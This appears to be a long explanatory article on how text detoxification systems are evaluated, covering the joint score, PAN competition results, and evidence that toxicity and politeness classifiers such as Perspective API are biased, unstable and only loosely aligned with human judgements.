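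Each rewrite's scores have to be multiplied together before averaging across rewrites, because otherwise one rewrite's strengths can offset another's failures. Suppose a system produces one clean but meaningless rewrite (1, 0, 1) and one faithful but toxic one (0, 1, 1). Its average scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which multiply to 0.25, although neither rewrite is usable. Multiplying each rewrite's scores first gives the correct result, 0.

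Multiplying the averages can also understate how many rewrites pass every test. In ParaDetox, human assessors judged the rewrites from a program that deletes rude words. They rated 78.5% as non-toxic, 44.5% as keeping their meaning and 36.5% as fluent. Those averages multiply to 13%, but 21% of the rewrites passed all three tests. The failures overlapped, presumably because a deletion that breaks the grammar often destroys the meaning too.

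### Which failures the joint score detects

J is low for systems that meet one requirement but fail another. In ParaDetox, copying the toxic sentence unchanged scored 1.0 for similarity but only 0.02 for style, so its J was 0.02. A system that retrieves a similar non-toxic sentence instead of writing one scored 0.97 for style and 0.86 for fluency, but only 0.36 for similarity, so its J was 0.31. A toxicity score alone would have ranked it near the top. Another system's output was mostly non-toxic but so garbled that its fluency was 0.19 and its J was 0.10.

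J can't detect a failure that all three components miss. A common example is a reversed or softened claim that keeps the original sentence's topic and most of its words. CondBERT, the program that fills gaps left by rude words, changed a complaint that the economies of Venezuela and Iraq were "still shit" to say that they "still exist today". CondBERT's average similarity score was 0.77, the same as for the human reference rewrites, but people judged that it kept the meaning in only 25% of cases.

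That error also affected the joint score, J, which ranked CondBERT and BART correctly but greatly understated the gap between them. CondBERT's automatic J was 0.62, and BART trained on ParaDetox scored 0.68. Human assessors judged 15% of CondBERT's rewrites fully successful, compared with 76% of BART's.

Measuring similarity to the original also penalises some necessary edits. An insult contributes to a sentence's embedding, so removing it lowers SIM even when the rewrite keeps all the content it should. That helps explain why careful human rewrites scored only 0.77 while untouched copies scored 1.0.

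Finally, J is an average, so it doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A system could score 0.6 by producing only mediocre rewrites, or by producing two excellent rewrites for every unusable one. The second kind of system might be better if a person reviews its suggestions, but worse if it posts them automatically.

### How the components have changed

The formula has stayed much the same since 2022, but researchers have replaced most of what goes into it.

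| Component | ParaDetox (2022) | PAN 2024 | PAN 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STA | Yes-or-no verdict of a toxicity classifier | Non-toxic probability from XLM-R | XLM-R probability, adjusted by comparison with the original and the reference |
| SIM | Embedding similarity to the original | LaBSE similarity to the original | LaBSE similarity to the original and to the reference |
| FL | Yes-or-no verdict of a grammar classifier | ChrF overlap with the reference | xCOMET score based on the original, rewrite and reference |

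ParaDetox used two classifiers built on RoBERTa, an English language model. One measured toxicity and the other checked whether a sentence was acceptable English. To avoid grading with the same classifier that selected sentences for the dataset, Logacheva and colleagues trained the grading classifier on a different half of Jigsaw's data.

To cover nine languages, the PAN organisers trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model, as a toxicity classifier on 5,000 labelled texts per language, half of them toxic, and used its probabilities directly. They measured similarity with LaBSE, which produces comparable embeddings across many languages. For fluency they switched to ChrF, the measure of character overlap with the reference, because an earlier study had found that reference-based measures matched human ratings well.

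ChrF is an odd measure of fluency because a natural rewrite scores badly if it uses different words from the one reference. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) criticise ChrF for discouraging variation without ensuring that the rewrite keeps the original meaning. They found almost no correlation between ChrF scores and human fluency ratings in several languages, including English.

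The 2025 organisers, Dementieva and colleagues, replaced ChrF with a compressed version of xCOMET, a model built to evaluate machine translation. They also added two rules for toxicity. A rewrite that the classifier considers more toxic than the original gets 0, and one that it considers less toxic than the reference gets 1. For similarity, they took a weighted sum:

SIM = w₁ cos(original, rewrite) + w₂ cos(rewrite, reference), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

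The second term gives some credit to a rewrite that departs from the original in the same way a person's rewrite did. But all three components now depend partly on a single reference, so an equally good rewrite that takes another approach can lose marks more than once. xCOMET is also sensitive to meaning, so J partly counts meaning twice.

These changes make scores from different years impossible to compare. An unchanged copy of the same 600 English test sentences scored 0.061 in 2024 and 0.353 in 2025, so the whole increase came from the new scoring method. A classifier allows fair comparison only while everyone uses the same version.

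### People and classifiers disagree at PAN 2024

PAN is a series of text analysis competitions in which teams work on the same task with the same data. The 2024 detoxification task covered English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. For the test phase, the organisers released 400 of the 1,000 pairs they had set aside in each language and asked for rewrites of the toxic sentences in the other 600. They received 31 test submissions and ranked them all automatically.

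People decided the final ranking because, as Dementieva and colleagues explained, human judgement "remains superior for making final decisions" in detoxification, even though models can now classify texts and represent their meanings. They also noticed that some teams had tuned their systems to the public leaderboard's measures, which risked overfitting. Seventeen teams confirmed their entries for the human evaluation, which used 100 sentences per language. The system in second place on the automatic leaderboard was not among these entries, so it received no human rating.

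The human raters answered slightly different questions from the ones the classifiers were built for. For toxicity, they saw the original and the rewrite in random order and chose the more toxic one. The rewrite got 1 if they chose the original, 0.5 if they chose neither and 0 if they chose the rewrite. For meaning, they answered yes or no, and for fluency, a rewrite got 1 if it was at least as fluent as the original. A rewrite that was still rude could therefore get full marks for toxicity if it was less rude than the original. This may be one reason the human scores were so much higher than the automatic ones, and it makes comparing the rankings more informative than comparing the raw scores.

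| Source of the rewrites | Automatic J, all languages | Human J, all languages | Automatic J, English | Human J, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SomethingAwful (mostly prompted LLaMA 3) | 0.431 | 0.774 | 0.522 | 0.864 |
| SmurfCat (fine-tuned mT0) | 0.523 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.832 |
| VitalyProtasov (fine-tuned mT0) | 0.445 | 0.723 | 0.531 | 0.691 |
| nikita.sushko (fine-tuned mT0) | 0.465 | 0.712 | 0.553 | 0.702 |
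| erehulka (prompted LLaMA 3) | 0.435 | 0.708 | 0.543 | 0.879 |
| Team cake (prompted Kimi) | 0.316 | 0.654 | 0.408 | 0.907 |
| Deletion of listed rude words | 0.302 | 0.560 | 0.447 | 0.470 |
| Human reference rewrites | 0.608 | 0.851 | 0.711 | 0.885 |

SmurfCat, which also used similarity and toxicity scores to choose among its own candidate rewrites, ranked first on the automatic leaderboard and second in the human evaluation. SomethingAwful won the human evaluation but ranked sixth on the automatic leaderboard.

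The human and automatic rankings still agreed quite well when scores were averaged over all nine languages. The five systems that people ranked highest were also the top five of 17 by the automatic score, though in a different order. For the 15 teams that entered every language, the published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.87. This is good evidence that J can separate strong multilingual systems from weak ones.

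In English, however, the same calculation for all 17 teams gives about 0.07, or almost no agreement. Team cake had the highest human score in English, but its automatic score was lower than that of a program that only deletes rude words. The fine-tuned mT0 systems that ranked first, second and fourth on the automatic measure ranked 8th, 14th and 15th in the human evaluation. With only 100 sentences per language, gaps of a few hundredths may be due to chance, but a gap as wide as the one between 0.907 and 0.691 is hard to explain that way.

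ChrF probably accounts for much of the disagreement. A model trained on reference rewrites learns to edit the way their writers did, while a prompted chatbot rewords more freely, so its output shares fewer character sequences with the reference. The overall correlation may be high largely because some systems failed outright in some languages, and both people and classifiers could recognise those failures. J failed at the harder task of telling good English systems apart.

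The Chinese results show that the scores aren't comparable across languages either. The human reference rewrites scored 0.201 in the automatic evaluation and 0.925 in the human evaluation. Team cake had the highest human evaluation score of any team, 0.838, but an automatic score of 0.086. The organisers concluded that the robustness of their automatic measures needed further investigation.

### PAN 2025 replaces the human ranking

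The 2025 competition added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), for a total of 15 languages. The organisers supplied training pairs only for the nine original languages, so for the six new ones teams had to transfer what their systems had learned from other languages. The competition received 26 test submissions.

This time the second ranking came from an LLM judge, a large language model that rates texts in place of people. Dementieva and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on human ratings from earlier competitions and used it to grade toxicity and meaning on 100 sentences per language. They did not report a new human ranking. None of the language models they tried could rate fluency well enough, so the second ranking reused the xCOMET scores from the first.

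| Languages | Ranking | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with training pairs | Automatic | ducanhhbtt, 0.6852 | MetaDetox, 0.6850 |
| Nine with training pairs | LLM judge | MetaDetox, 0.812 | ducanhhbtt, 0.798 |
| Six without training pairs | Automatic | ducanhhbtt, 0.643 | adugeen, 0.623 |
| Six without training pairs | LLM judge | adugeen, 0.722 | ducanhhbtt, 0.720 |

In both groups of languages, the same two teams took the top two places in each ranking, but in opposite order. The rankings agreed more closely than in 2024, but this agreement is weaker evidence for the automatic score because the rankings shared their fluency component and no person rated the new systems. Rerunning the scoring script on the same outputs should give the same winner, but the automatic lead in the first group was only 0.0002, so a slightly different set of test sentences could easily give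 another.

The new scoring still had problems in less widely used languages. In Amharic, unchanged copies of the toxic sentences scored 0.461, higher than rewrites by GPT-4 (0.412) and the overall winner, ducanhhbtt (0.446). The copies averaged 0.73 on style accuracy, which means that many of the offensive originals received toxicity scores that marked them as largely acceptable. Multiplying the components could not correct this, because copies also score well on similarity and fluency. The LLM judge gave the copies 0.380, which ranked them second to last.

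PAN did not run the detoxification task again in 2026. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) lists five other tasks: AI-text detection, watermarking, writing-style analysis, plagiarism detection and reasoning-trajectory detection. The 2024 competition therefore remains the only PAN detoxification task with a full human ranking against which to check the automatic one.

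## The case that toxicity scores are not valid measurements

A classifier that applies the same standard to every system can still measure the wrong thing. Hartmann and colleagues make this case using a review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. In 83 of the papers, researchers tested Perspective as one detection system among others. In another 140 they used it as a measuring tool, so any error in its scores became an error in their findings. Of these 140, 61 graded the output of language models, 50 studied online debate and 29 filtered training data. The remaining 18 papers criticise Perspective. The counts are approximate, because one researcher sorted the papers by hand and a language model given the same excerpts assigned the same type of use in only 80% of cases.

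Much of the critique also applies to detoxification systems that don't use Perspective. The ParaDetox classifiers and Detoxify were trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, so they inherit Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. But problems with the Perspective service, such as unannounced updates, don't affect a classifier that researchers can download and keep.

### From a concept to a score

Hartmann and colleagues judge Perspective by the standards social scientists apply to questionnaires and tests. Researchers start with a concept, a broad and often disputed idea such as online abuse. They narrow it to a construct, an explicit definition of what they mean to measure, and then build an instrument that produces the scores. A score has construct validity if there is evidence that it measures the intended concept. A mistake in defining the construct or building the instrument can undermine that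 validity.

Jigsaw defines toxic comments partly by whether they are likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that toxic comments often have the opposite effect. In one experiment, people spent less time on a social media site when toxic content was removed from their feeds. Another study found that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees than civil ones. Presumably some readers leave while others stay to argue, in which case the effect depends on the reader and no score based on the text alone can capture it.

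The labelling rules don't match the definition either. The published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Jigsaw told raters that either one was enough. A programmer who tells colleagues "this damn code is garbage" is being rude, but nobody would leave over it, and a rater could still label the comment toxic. A rewriting model trained on such labels would clean up the remark without keeping anyone in the discussion. Standard accuracy tests can't reveal the problem because the test labels usually come from the same scheme, so high agreement with them shows only that the classifier has learned the scheme.

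Perspective also scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what, so "you idiot" gets the same score between old friends as between strangers. Its scores are also unreliable for counterspeech, in which someone repeats an insult to object to it. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation doesn't mention. A rewriter trained on that score could leave an insult in the last paragraph of a long post without affecting the score.

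Finally, Bayes' rule shows why it matters that Jigsaw normalised the scores to an even split of toxic and non-toxic texts. Suppose that a score *s* would be an accurate probability under an even split. If the real share of toxic texts is π, the odds that a text with that score is toxic are:

odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [π / (1 − π)]

If a classifier is calibrated on an even split of toxic and non-toxic comments, a score of 0.8 means the odds that a comment is toxic are 4 to 1. In a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, those odds must be multiplied by about 0.053 (5/95), which gives odds of 0.21, or a probability of 17%. The same problem affects style accuracy (STA) when researchers compute it as an average probability. A good rewriter leaves few toxic texts, so its output is far from an even split, and an average of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of the rewrites are clean.

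Researchers have also introduced errors by using the score to measure constructs it was never meant to cover. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress reached an F1 of no more than 0.33 at any threshold when compared with human judgements of political incivility. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Because incivility differs from toxicity, the result is stronger evidence that Perspective was the wrong tool for this task than that it measures toxicity poorly.

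### The same text can get a different score later

Perspective's scores were not even reliable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering versions or announcing every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts.

Pozzobon and colleagues began with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 English sentences from the web, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. Each sentence is split into a prompt and a continuation, and researchers give the prompts to a language model to see how toxic its own continuations are. The published scores date from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report this as a 49% reduction, though the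 two counts give 46%. Only 5,228 of the full sentences were still in the top quarter of the scale.

The rescoring also changed rankings. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a public benchmark that then covered 37 models. Its organisers scored each model's output when they added the model. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored output in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. On the main toxicity measure, 13 models got a new score and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd on the same text. The score changes were smaller than the rank changes suggest, averaging 0.018, and the least toxic models' scores hardly changed.

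Old scores can make a new method look better than it is. In a summary of the work, Pozzobon (2023) reports that GPT-3's average worst-case toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62 through rescoring alone. Anyone who scored a new model in 2023 and copied GPT-3's figure from the 2020 paper would have credited the new model with up to 0.13 of improvement that came from changes in the scorer. Rescoring also changed some methods' scores more than others. UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, looked worse relative to its competitors after rescoring than in its original paper, published only months earlier.

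Many of the score changes after retraining corrected mistakes. The sentence "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and a sentence about arthropods dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. A prompt containing the word "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. Retraining probably made Perspective more valid, but it also broke comparisons with earlier work. Version numbers would have let researchers use the improved model and still compare their results with earlier ones.

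Nobody will be able to rescore texts with Perspective after its service ends on 31 December 2026. In its closure notice, Jigsaw says there is less demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced, and offers no help with moving to another service. Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets and benchmarks through Perspective and archived the scores of 5.9 million texts, including 4,908 from the Japanese TextDetox data. They recorded the date of each query because Perspective has no public version number. The archive contains scores and record identifiers but not the texts. Researchers have to fetch those from the original datasets, and some social media posts may have disappeared. Developers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on old texts, but not to get Perspective scores for new rewrites.

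### Errors that fall on particular groups

A classifier's random mistakes mostly average out over a large enough test set, but its systematic mistakes don't. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. Identity terms often appear in abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the terms themselves as signs of abuse.

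Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a similar problem with African-American English. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and the equivalent "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of the dialect don't regard the phrase as offensive. To see where such errors come from, the researchers examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled for abuse. They used a model to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. In both collections, tweets in African-American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive".

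Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the other classifier, the rates of false "abusive" labels were 26.0% and 4.5%. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets.

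The bias is much weaker in everyday text. The correlation between African-American English and Perspective's toxicity score was 0.06 in a random sample of tweets, compared with 0.31 and 0.45 in the two abuse collections. Detoxification data is more like the abuse collections, because researchers select it for signs of toxicity.

Some of the bias seems to come from raters who lack context. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers, about three-quarters of them white, whether tweets could offend anyone. With no extra information, the workers answered "yes" in 42.5% of their ratings of African-American English tweets. That fell to 33.1% when the task named the dialect and to 30.1% when it mentioned the author's likely race. The experiment shows that the same words can get different labels depending on what the rater knows. It doesn't establish which ratings were right, because some workers may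 have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Toxicity scores can also be higher for German text than for its English translation. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) scored about 1.2 million German tweets on COVID-19 vaccines and their machine translations into English. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Translation software might have softened the insults, but the scores of Italian tweets barely changed when the tweets were translated into English, and rose when they were translated into German. Summaries of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, which are rarely abusive, also scored higher in German than in English.

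In a sample of tweets from 11 European countries, ten exact values accounted for more than 10% of the toxicity scores in German-speaking countries, while scores elsewhere followed a smooth curve. This clustering suggests a fault in the model. Nogara and colleagues ruled out umlauts and particular words as the cause but couldn't inspect the model to find the real one. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove ten times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets.

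Classifiers also miss abuse. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers recognise only from background knowledge. Perspective scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A study of German Telegram messages, which Nogara and colleagues cite, found that well-known antisemitic codes could substantially lower a message's score.

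### What these errors could do to a rewriter

A rewriter trained on a biased score is rewarded for removing whatever the classifier wrongly scores as toxic. The first pair of sentences below comes from Sap and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Error in the score | Original | Rewrite likely to score better | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect read as toxic | "I saw his ass yesterday." | "I saw him yesterday." | A harmless sentence loses its dialect |
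| Identity term read as toxic | "As a gay man, I think this policy is rubbish." | "I think this policy is not good." | The reader no longer knows who is speaking |
| Counterspeech read as abuse | "Stop calling refugees vermin." | "Please be kind to refugees." | The objection no longer says what it objects to |
| Implicit hate missed | "Those vermin ruined our street." | "Our street was nice before those people came." | The hostility stays, without the insult |

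Multiplying by similarity and fluency doesn't necessarily prevent this. With Perspective's scores as the grader, an unchanged copy of the dialect sentence has a style accuracy of 0.05, so its joint score is at most 0.05. The standard English version has a style accuracy of 0.94, so even with a similarity of only 0.8 and a fluency of 0.9, its joint score would be 0.68. The rewriter would therefore get a much higher reward for erasing the dialect than for leaving a harmless sentence alone.

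The same bias can affect the training data. If the classifier that selects sentences for a dataset like ParaDetox mistakes dialect for toxicity, it will send crowd workers harmless sentences to detoxify. The workers could reject them, but Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests that many would make the same mistake.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, observed this kind of damage in text generation. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

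The damage grew with the strength of the detoxification. Another method, GeDi, steers a language model much as ParaGeDi steers a paraphraser. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Xu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods made the text less toxic, but quality suffered more when the tweet was in African-American English, and the models tended to change the subject.

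These models continued texts rather than rewriting them, so the size of the effect may differ for a rewriter, which has the original sentence to work from. But the cause would still be the association between toxic labels and dialect and identity terms in Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, which all four methods learned from.

### Politeness scores beyond English requests

Politeness classifiers are based on narrower data. The Stanford Politeness Corpus contains only requests from two websites, rated by people in the United States. According to the survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), the study that introduced politeness rewriting similarly restricted the task to North American English speakers, and it defined impoliteness as a lack of politeness markers. That definition counts neutral sentences, such as "The library closes at six," as impolite.

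The best evidence that English labels carry over to other languages comes from Srinivasan and Choi (2022), in *TyDiP*. They collected 500 requests from Wikipedia talk pages in each of nine languages, with three ratings per request from native speakers. They trained a multilingual model on English requests alone and tested whether it could separate the most polite quarter of requests in each language from the least polite quarter. It was right 89% of the time in English and an average of 81% in the other languages. Guessing would score 50%, so some of what the model learned from English applies to the other languages.

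Accuracy varied widely around the average, from 87% in Hindi to 67% in Russian. In six of the nine languages, the model was at least 10 points less accurate than the researchers' estimate for human raters. The study's design may also favour finding transfer, because Srinivasan and Choi screened raters using requests that an English-trained classifier had confidently rated, and dropped people whose answers differed greatly from its predictions. This would remove careless raters, but it could also exclude native speakers whose sense of politeness differs from the American one.

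*Studying Politeness across Cultures using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (Li, Hickman and colleagues, 2020) compared native speakers' politeness ratings of 5,300 tweets from the United States and 5,300 posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform. Expressing thanks correlated with politeness on both platforms, but almost three times as strongly on Weibo. Posts containing "you" tended to be rated less polite on Weibo but not on Twitter. Li and colleagues suggest that the word can sound like an interrogation in Mandarin, where speakers often leave pronouns out. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the platforms differ in more than culture and only two people rated most posts.

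A rewriter that softened Mandarin requests with "could you", as Americans do, might therefore make them ruder unless it used the honorific form of "you". Li and colleagues cite a generous Mandarin invitation that translates as "Come and eat with us, or I will get mad at you!" A classifier trained on English might well mistake this for a threat, and a rewriter that removed the supposed threat would make the invitation less warm.

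The setting matters even within English, as the Stanford classifier's weaker results on an unfamiliar site suggested. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on tweets using the features designed for the Stanford requests, and it reached an F1 of 0.66. A classifier using word lists covering emotion, swearing and informal speech reached 0.77. Features that work for requests between editors miss much of what makes a tweet polite or rude.

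Researchers can instead train classifiers on labels from native speakers. *The FIX Benchmark* (2024) uses 22,800 Wikipedia conversation snippets in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, each rated by native speakers. It notes that politeness in Japan often involves acknowledging other people's place, while in Spanish-speaking countries it centres on mutual respect. Native speakers' labels account for differences between languages, but not for differences between Wikipedia and other settings.

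### Replies to the critique

Perspective's defenders can point out that its faults are well known because Jigsaw was unusually open about them. Jigsaw published training data, model descriptions and the results of its own bias tests, then ran a public competition on identity bias. Hartmann and colleagues accept this point, writing that nobody has comparable evidence about closed competitors and that their own critique may under-represent cases where Perspective worked well. Perspective's documented faults are therefore no reason to prefer a tool that nobody has examined, but they are still a reason not to treat its score as a measurement of toxicity in general.

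In a test on a representative day of Twitter posts, Perspective detected hate speech better than academic models did, but its performance was still very poor. This result supports choosing Perspective over those models for a first pass through a large volume of posts, with people checking the results. A score used as a reward or a final grade needs to be more accurate, because no person checks each one.

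The most important reply for detoxification is that a flawed classifier can still compare systems. If it overestimates the toxicity of every German text by the same amount, it can still rank two German rewriters correctly. Researchers who score all systems on the same day also avoid differences caused by retraining the classifier. The PAN task covers only explicit insults and obscenities, which classifiers recognise far better than veiled hostility.

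This defence works as long as the errors affect all the systems equally. But if a classifier is biased against African-American English, a rewriter that removes insults and also turns the dialect into standard English can score better than one that only removes the same insults. To detect this, researchers would need to report scores separately for texts in different dialects and texts that mention identities, and have people who know the dialect read the rewrites.

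## Do the scores agree with human judges?

A biased classifier can still compare systems fairly well if its scores rise and fall with people's judgements. To test this, researchers ask people to rate many rewrites, score the same rewrites with the classifier, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores.

In 2019, Mir and colleagues proposed separate automatic measures for style transfer, covering the strength of the style change, the preservation of content and the naturalness of the text, and checked them against human ratings. In 2025, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* that there was still no consensus on which measures to use.

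### How to test a score

Most studies report one of two correlation coefficients. Pearson's *r* measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ compares only their order. If people and a classifier each rank *n* systems without ties, and *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Both coefficients run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

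Researchers can calculate them at two levels. At the sentence level, every rewrite is a data point. At the system level, they first average each system's scores over the test set, so every system is a data point. The two levels can give very different results, because averaging removes random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose the automatic score for rewrite *i* by system *j* is

s_ij = q_ij + b_j + e_ij

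where *q* is the quality that people see, *b* is a bias for or against that system's way of writing, and *e* is random error. If the random errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging over 600 sentences shrinks them to about 0.01 (0.3/√600). A bias of 0.05 against systems that paraphrase freely stays at 0.05 however long the test is. A noisy classifier can therefore rank systems almost perfectly, while a classifier that is right about most sentences can still misjudge two systems that write differently.

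### Fifteen sets of Russian rewrites

Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, tested both levels using a Russian detoxification competition with 875 test sentences. They compared rewrites from ten teams, four baseline systems and the human references. Crowd workers judged whether each rewrite was offensive, kept the meaning and was at least as fluent as the original. The automatic scores used the same kinds of components as ParaDetox.

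| Quality | Single sentences (Spearman) | Systems (Spearman) | Systems (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxicity | 0.418 | 0.376 | 0.695 |
| Meaning | 0.251 | 0.031 | −0.153 |
| Fluency | 0.015 | 0.288 | −0.116 |
| Joint score | 0.141 | 0.350 | 0.278 |

Toxicity scores agreed best with human judgments, but their Pearson correlation of 0.695 overstates the agreement. It depends heavily on three entries that left much of the abuse in place: unchanged copies of the input, a program that deletes rude words, and one that replaces them. People and the classifier both scored these three low, which produces a strong linear trend but doesn't show that they agree about the other twelve entries.

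Two entries account for most of the disagreement on the joint score. One team trained its model on artificial examples with high automatic scores, and its system ranked first on the automatic score but last with human judges. The other entry is the set of human references, which the judges ranked first despite its 11th place on the automatic score. Without those two, the published averages give a rank correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.35. This good agreement comes mainly from separating competent systems from poor ones. Among the seven systems that people rated highest, the correlation is only 0.29.

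These figures are also imprecise because they come from only 15 systems. With that few, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, which is consistent with both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

At the sentence level, agreement with human judges varied with the kind of system. The toxicity classifier agreed with them most on the two programs that delete or replace individual rude words, because their output is easy to classify. It agreed least on the human references and on the system trained to score highly. Similarity and fluency scores were also less reliable for models that paraphrase than for the word-replacement program. Logacheva and colleagues concluded that automatic evaluation "might fail exactly where we need it most", which is in telling good models apart.

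ChrF, which measures character overlap with a reference, had a surprisingly high system-level Spearman correlation with the human joint score. At 0.735, it was about twice that of J. But unchanged toxic copies scored 0.56 on ChrF, as high as some of the best systems, so a system can score well without removing any toxicity. The result also seems to conflict with the near-zero correlations between ChrF and human fluency ratings that Protasov and colleagues later found in several languages. However, the 0.735 correlation concerns the overall quality of 15 systems for Russian, while the later correlations concern the fluency of individual rewrites.

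### How far people agree with one another

Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. Logacheva and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The crowd workers reached 0.522 for toxicity, 0.448 for meaning and 0.394 for fluency. Experts agreed only slightly more, at 0.584, 0.458 and 0.463, so careless workers can't be the main cause of the disagreement. The questions are subjective, though somewhat less so for toxicity than for meaning and fluency.

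Combining more ratings makes the final labels more accurate. With three ratings per rewrite, about 10% of the labels were wrong. With ten, the error rate was at most 3% for toxicity and meaning and 6% for fluency. The 2024 PAN competition, which supplied the human ratings for most later studies, used three raters per item.

Errors in human labels limit how well any automatic score can correlate with those labels. If the labels are wrong 10% of the time at random and half of the rewrites are good, a perfect yes-or-no grader's correlation with the labels is 1 − 2 × 0.10, or 0.8. The limit is lower when nearly all rewrites are good, because a few wrong labels can then outnumber the real failures. If 92% are good, the correlation falls to about 0.59.

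Fluency ratings are lopsided in this way. When Dementieva and colleagues combined ratings from the Russian competition and PAN 2024 to train a language model as a judge, 11,295 of the 12,279 training pairs were labelled as fluent as the original. A judge that always answered "fluent" would be right 92% of the time but could never spot a bad sentence. Low correlations for fluency therefore partly reflect this imbalance. But rater error can't explain the Russian fluency score's correlation of 0.015, because that study used at least ten ratings per sentence.

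Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. If six people in ten find a remark offensive, neither "offensive" nor "not offensive" is simply correct. A classifier trained to predict the share of people who object should be tested against that share, because a majority label doesn't record how large the share was.

### Scoring toxicity relative to the original and the reference

Protasov and colleagues ran the largest test of detoxification metrics. They used the PAN 2024 human ratings, which cover 20 systems in nine languages, with 100 toxic inputs per language. Some systems had not entered every language, so there were 16,600 rated pairs of originals and rewrites rather than 18,000. They calculated Pearson correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings for each language.

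The raters whom Dementieva and colleagues recruited for PAN 2024 had compared each rewrite with the original, which a plain classifier score ignores. Protasov and colleagues proposed the relative score that PAN adopted in 2025. If *P* is the classifier's probability that a text is non-toxic, the score's two rules are:

- score = 0 if P(rewrite) < P(original)
- score = 1 if P(rewrite) ≥ P(reference)

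They give no separate formula for rewrites that fall between the original and the reference, which presumably keep their own probability.

In an invented example, the original is "As a gay man, I think this policy is crap," with a *P* of 0.10, and the reference is "As a gay man, I think this policy is bad." The classifier wrongly treats the word "gay" as a sign of abuse and gives the reference a *P* of only 0.55.

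| Rewrite | Plain score, P | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| "As a gay man, I think this policy is poor." | 0.58 | 1 |
| "As a gay man, I think this policy is rubbish." | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "As a gay man, I think this crap policy is for idiots." | 0.04 | 0 |

The first rewrite is harmless, but its plain score is lower because it mentions the speaker's identity. It gets the maximum relative score because the reference contains the same word, so the same bias lowers the reference's score too. This reduces the reward for deleting identity terms, at least where the reference keeps them.

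The rules also have odd effects. A rewrite with a *P* of 0.54 would score 0.54, while one with 0.55 would score 1, although no reader could tell them apart. An unchanged copy avoids the zero because it is exactly as toxic as the original, and it scores 1 if the classifier mistakenly rates the reference as no less toxic than the original. The score also cannot be computed for text that nobody has rewritten by hand.

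Protasov and colleagues compared the relative score with plain scores from PAN's 2024 classifier and a newer version trained on 15 languages. The relative score, which used the newer classifier, correlated best with human ratings in every language except English, where the 2024 classifier's plain score did slightly better. The newer classifier's plain score correlated better than the older one's in all nine languages, so some of the improvement came from retraining. Comparison with the original and the reference improved the correlation further in eight languages.

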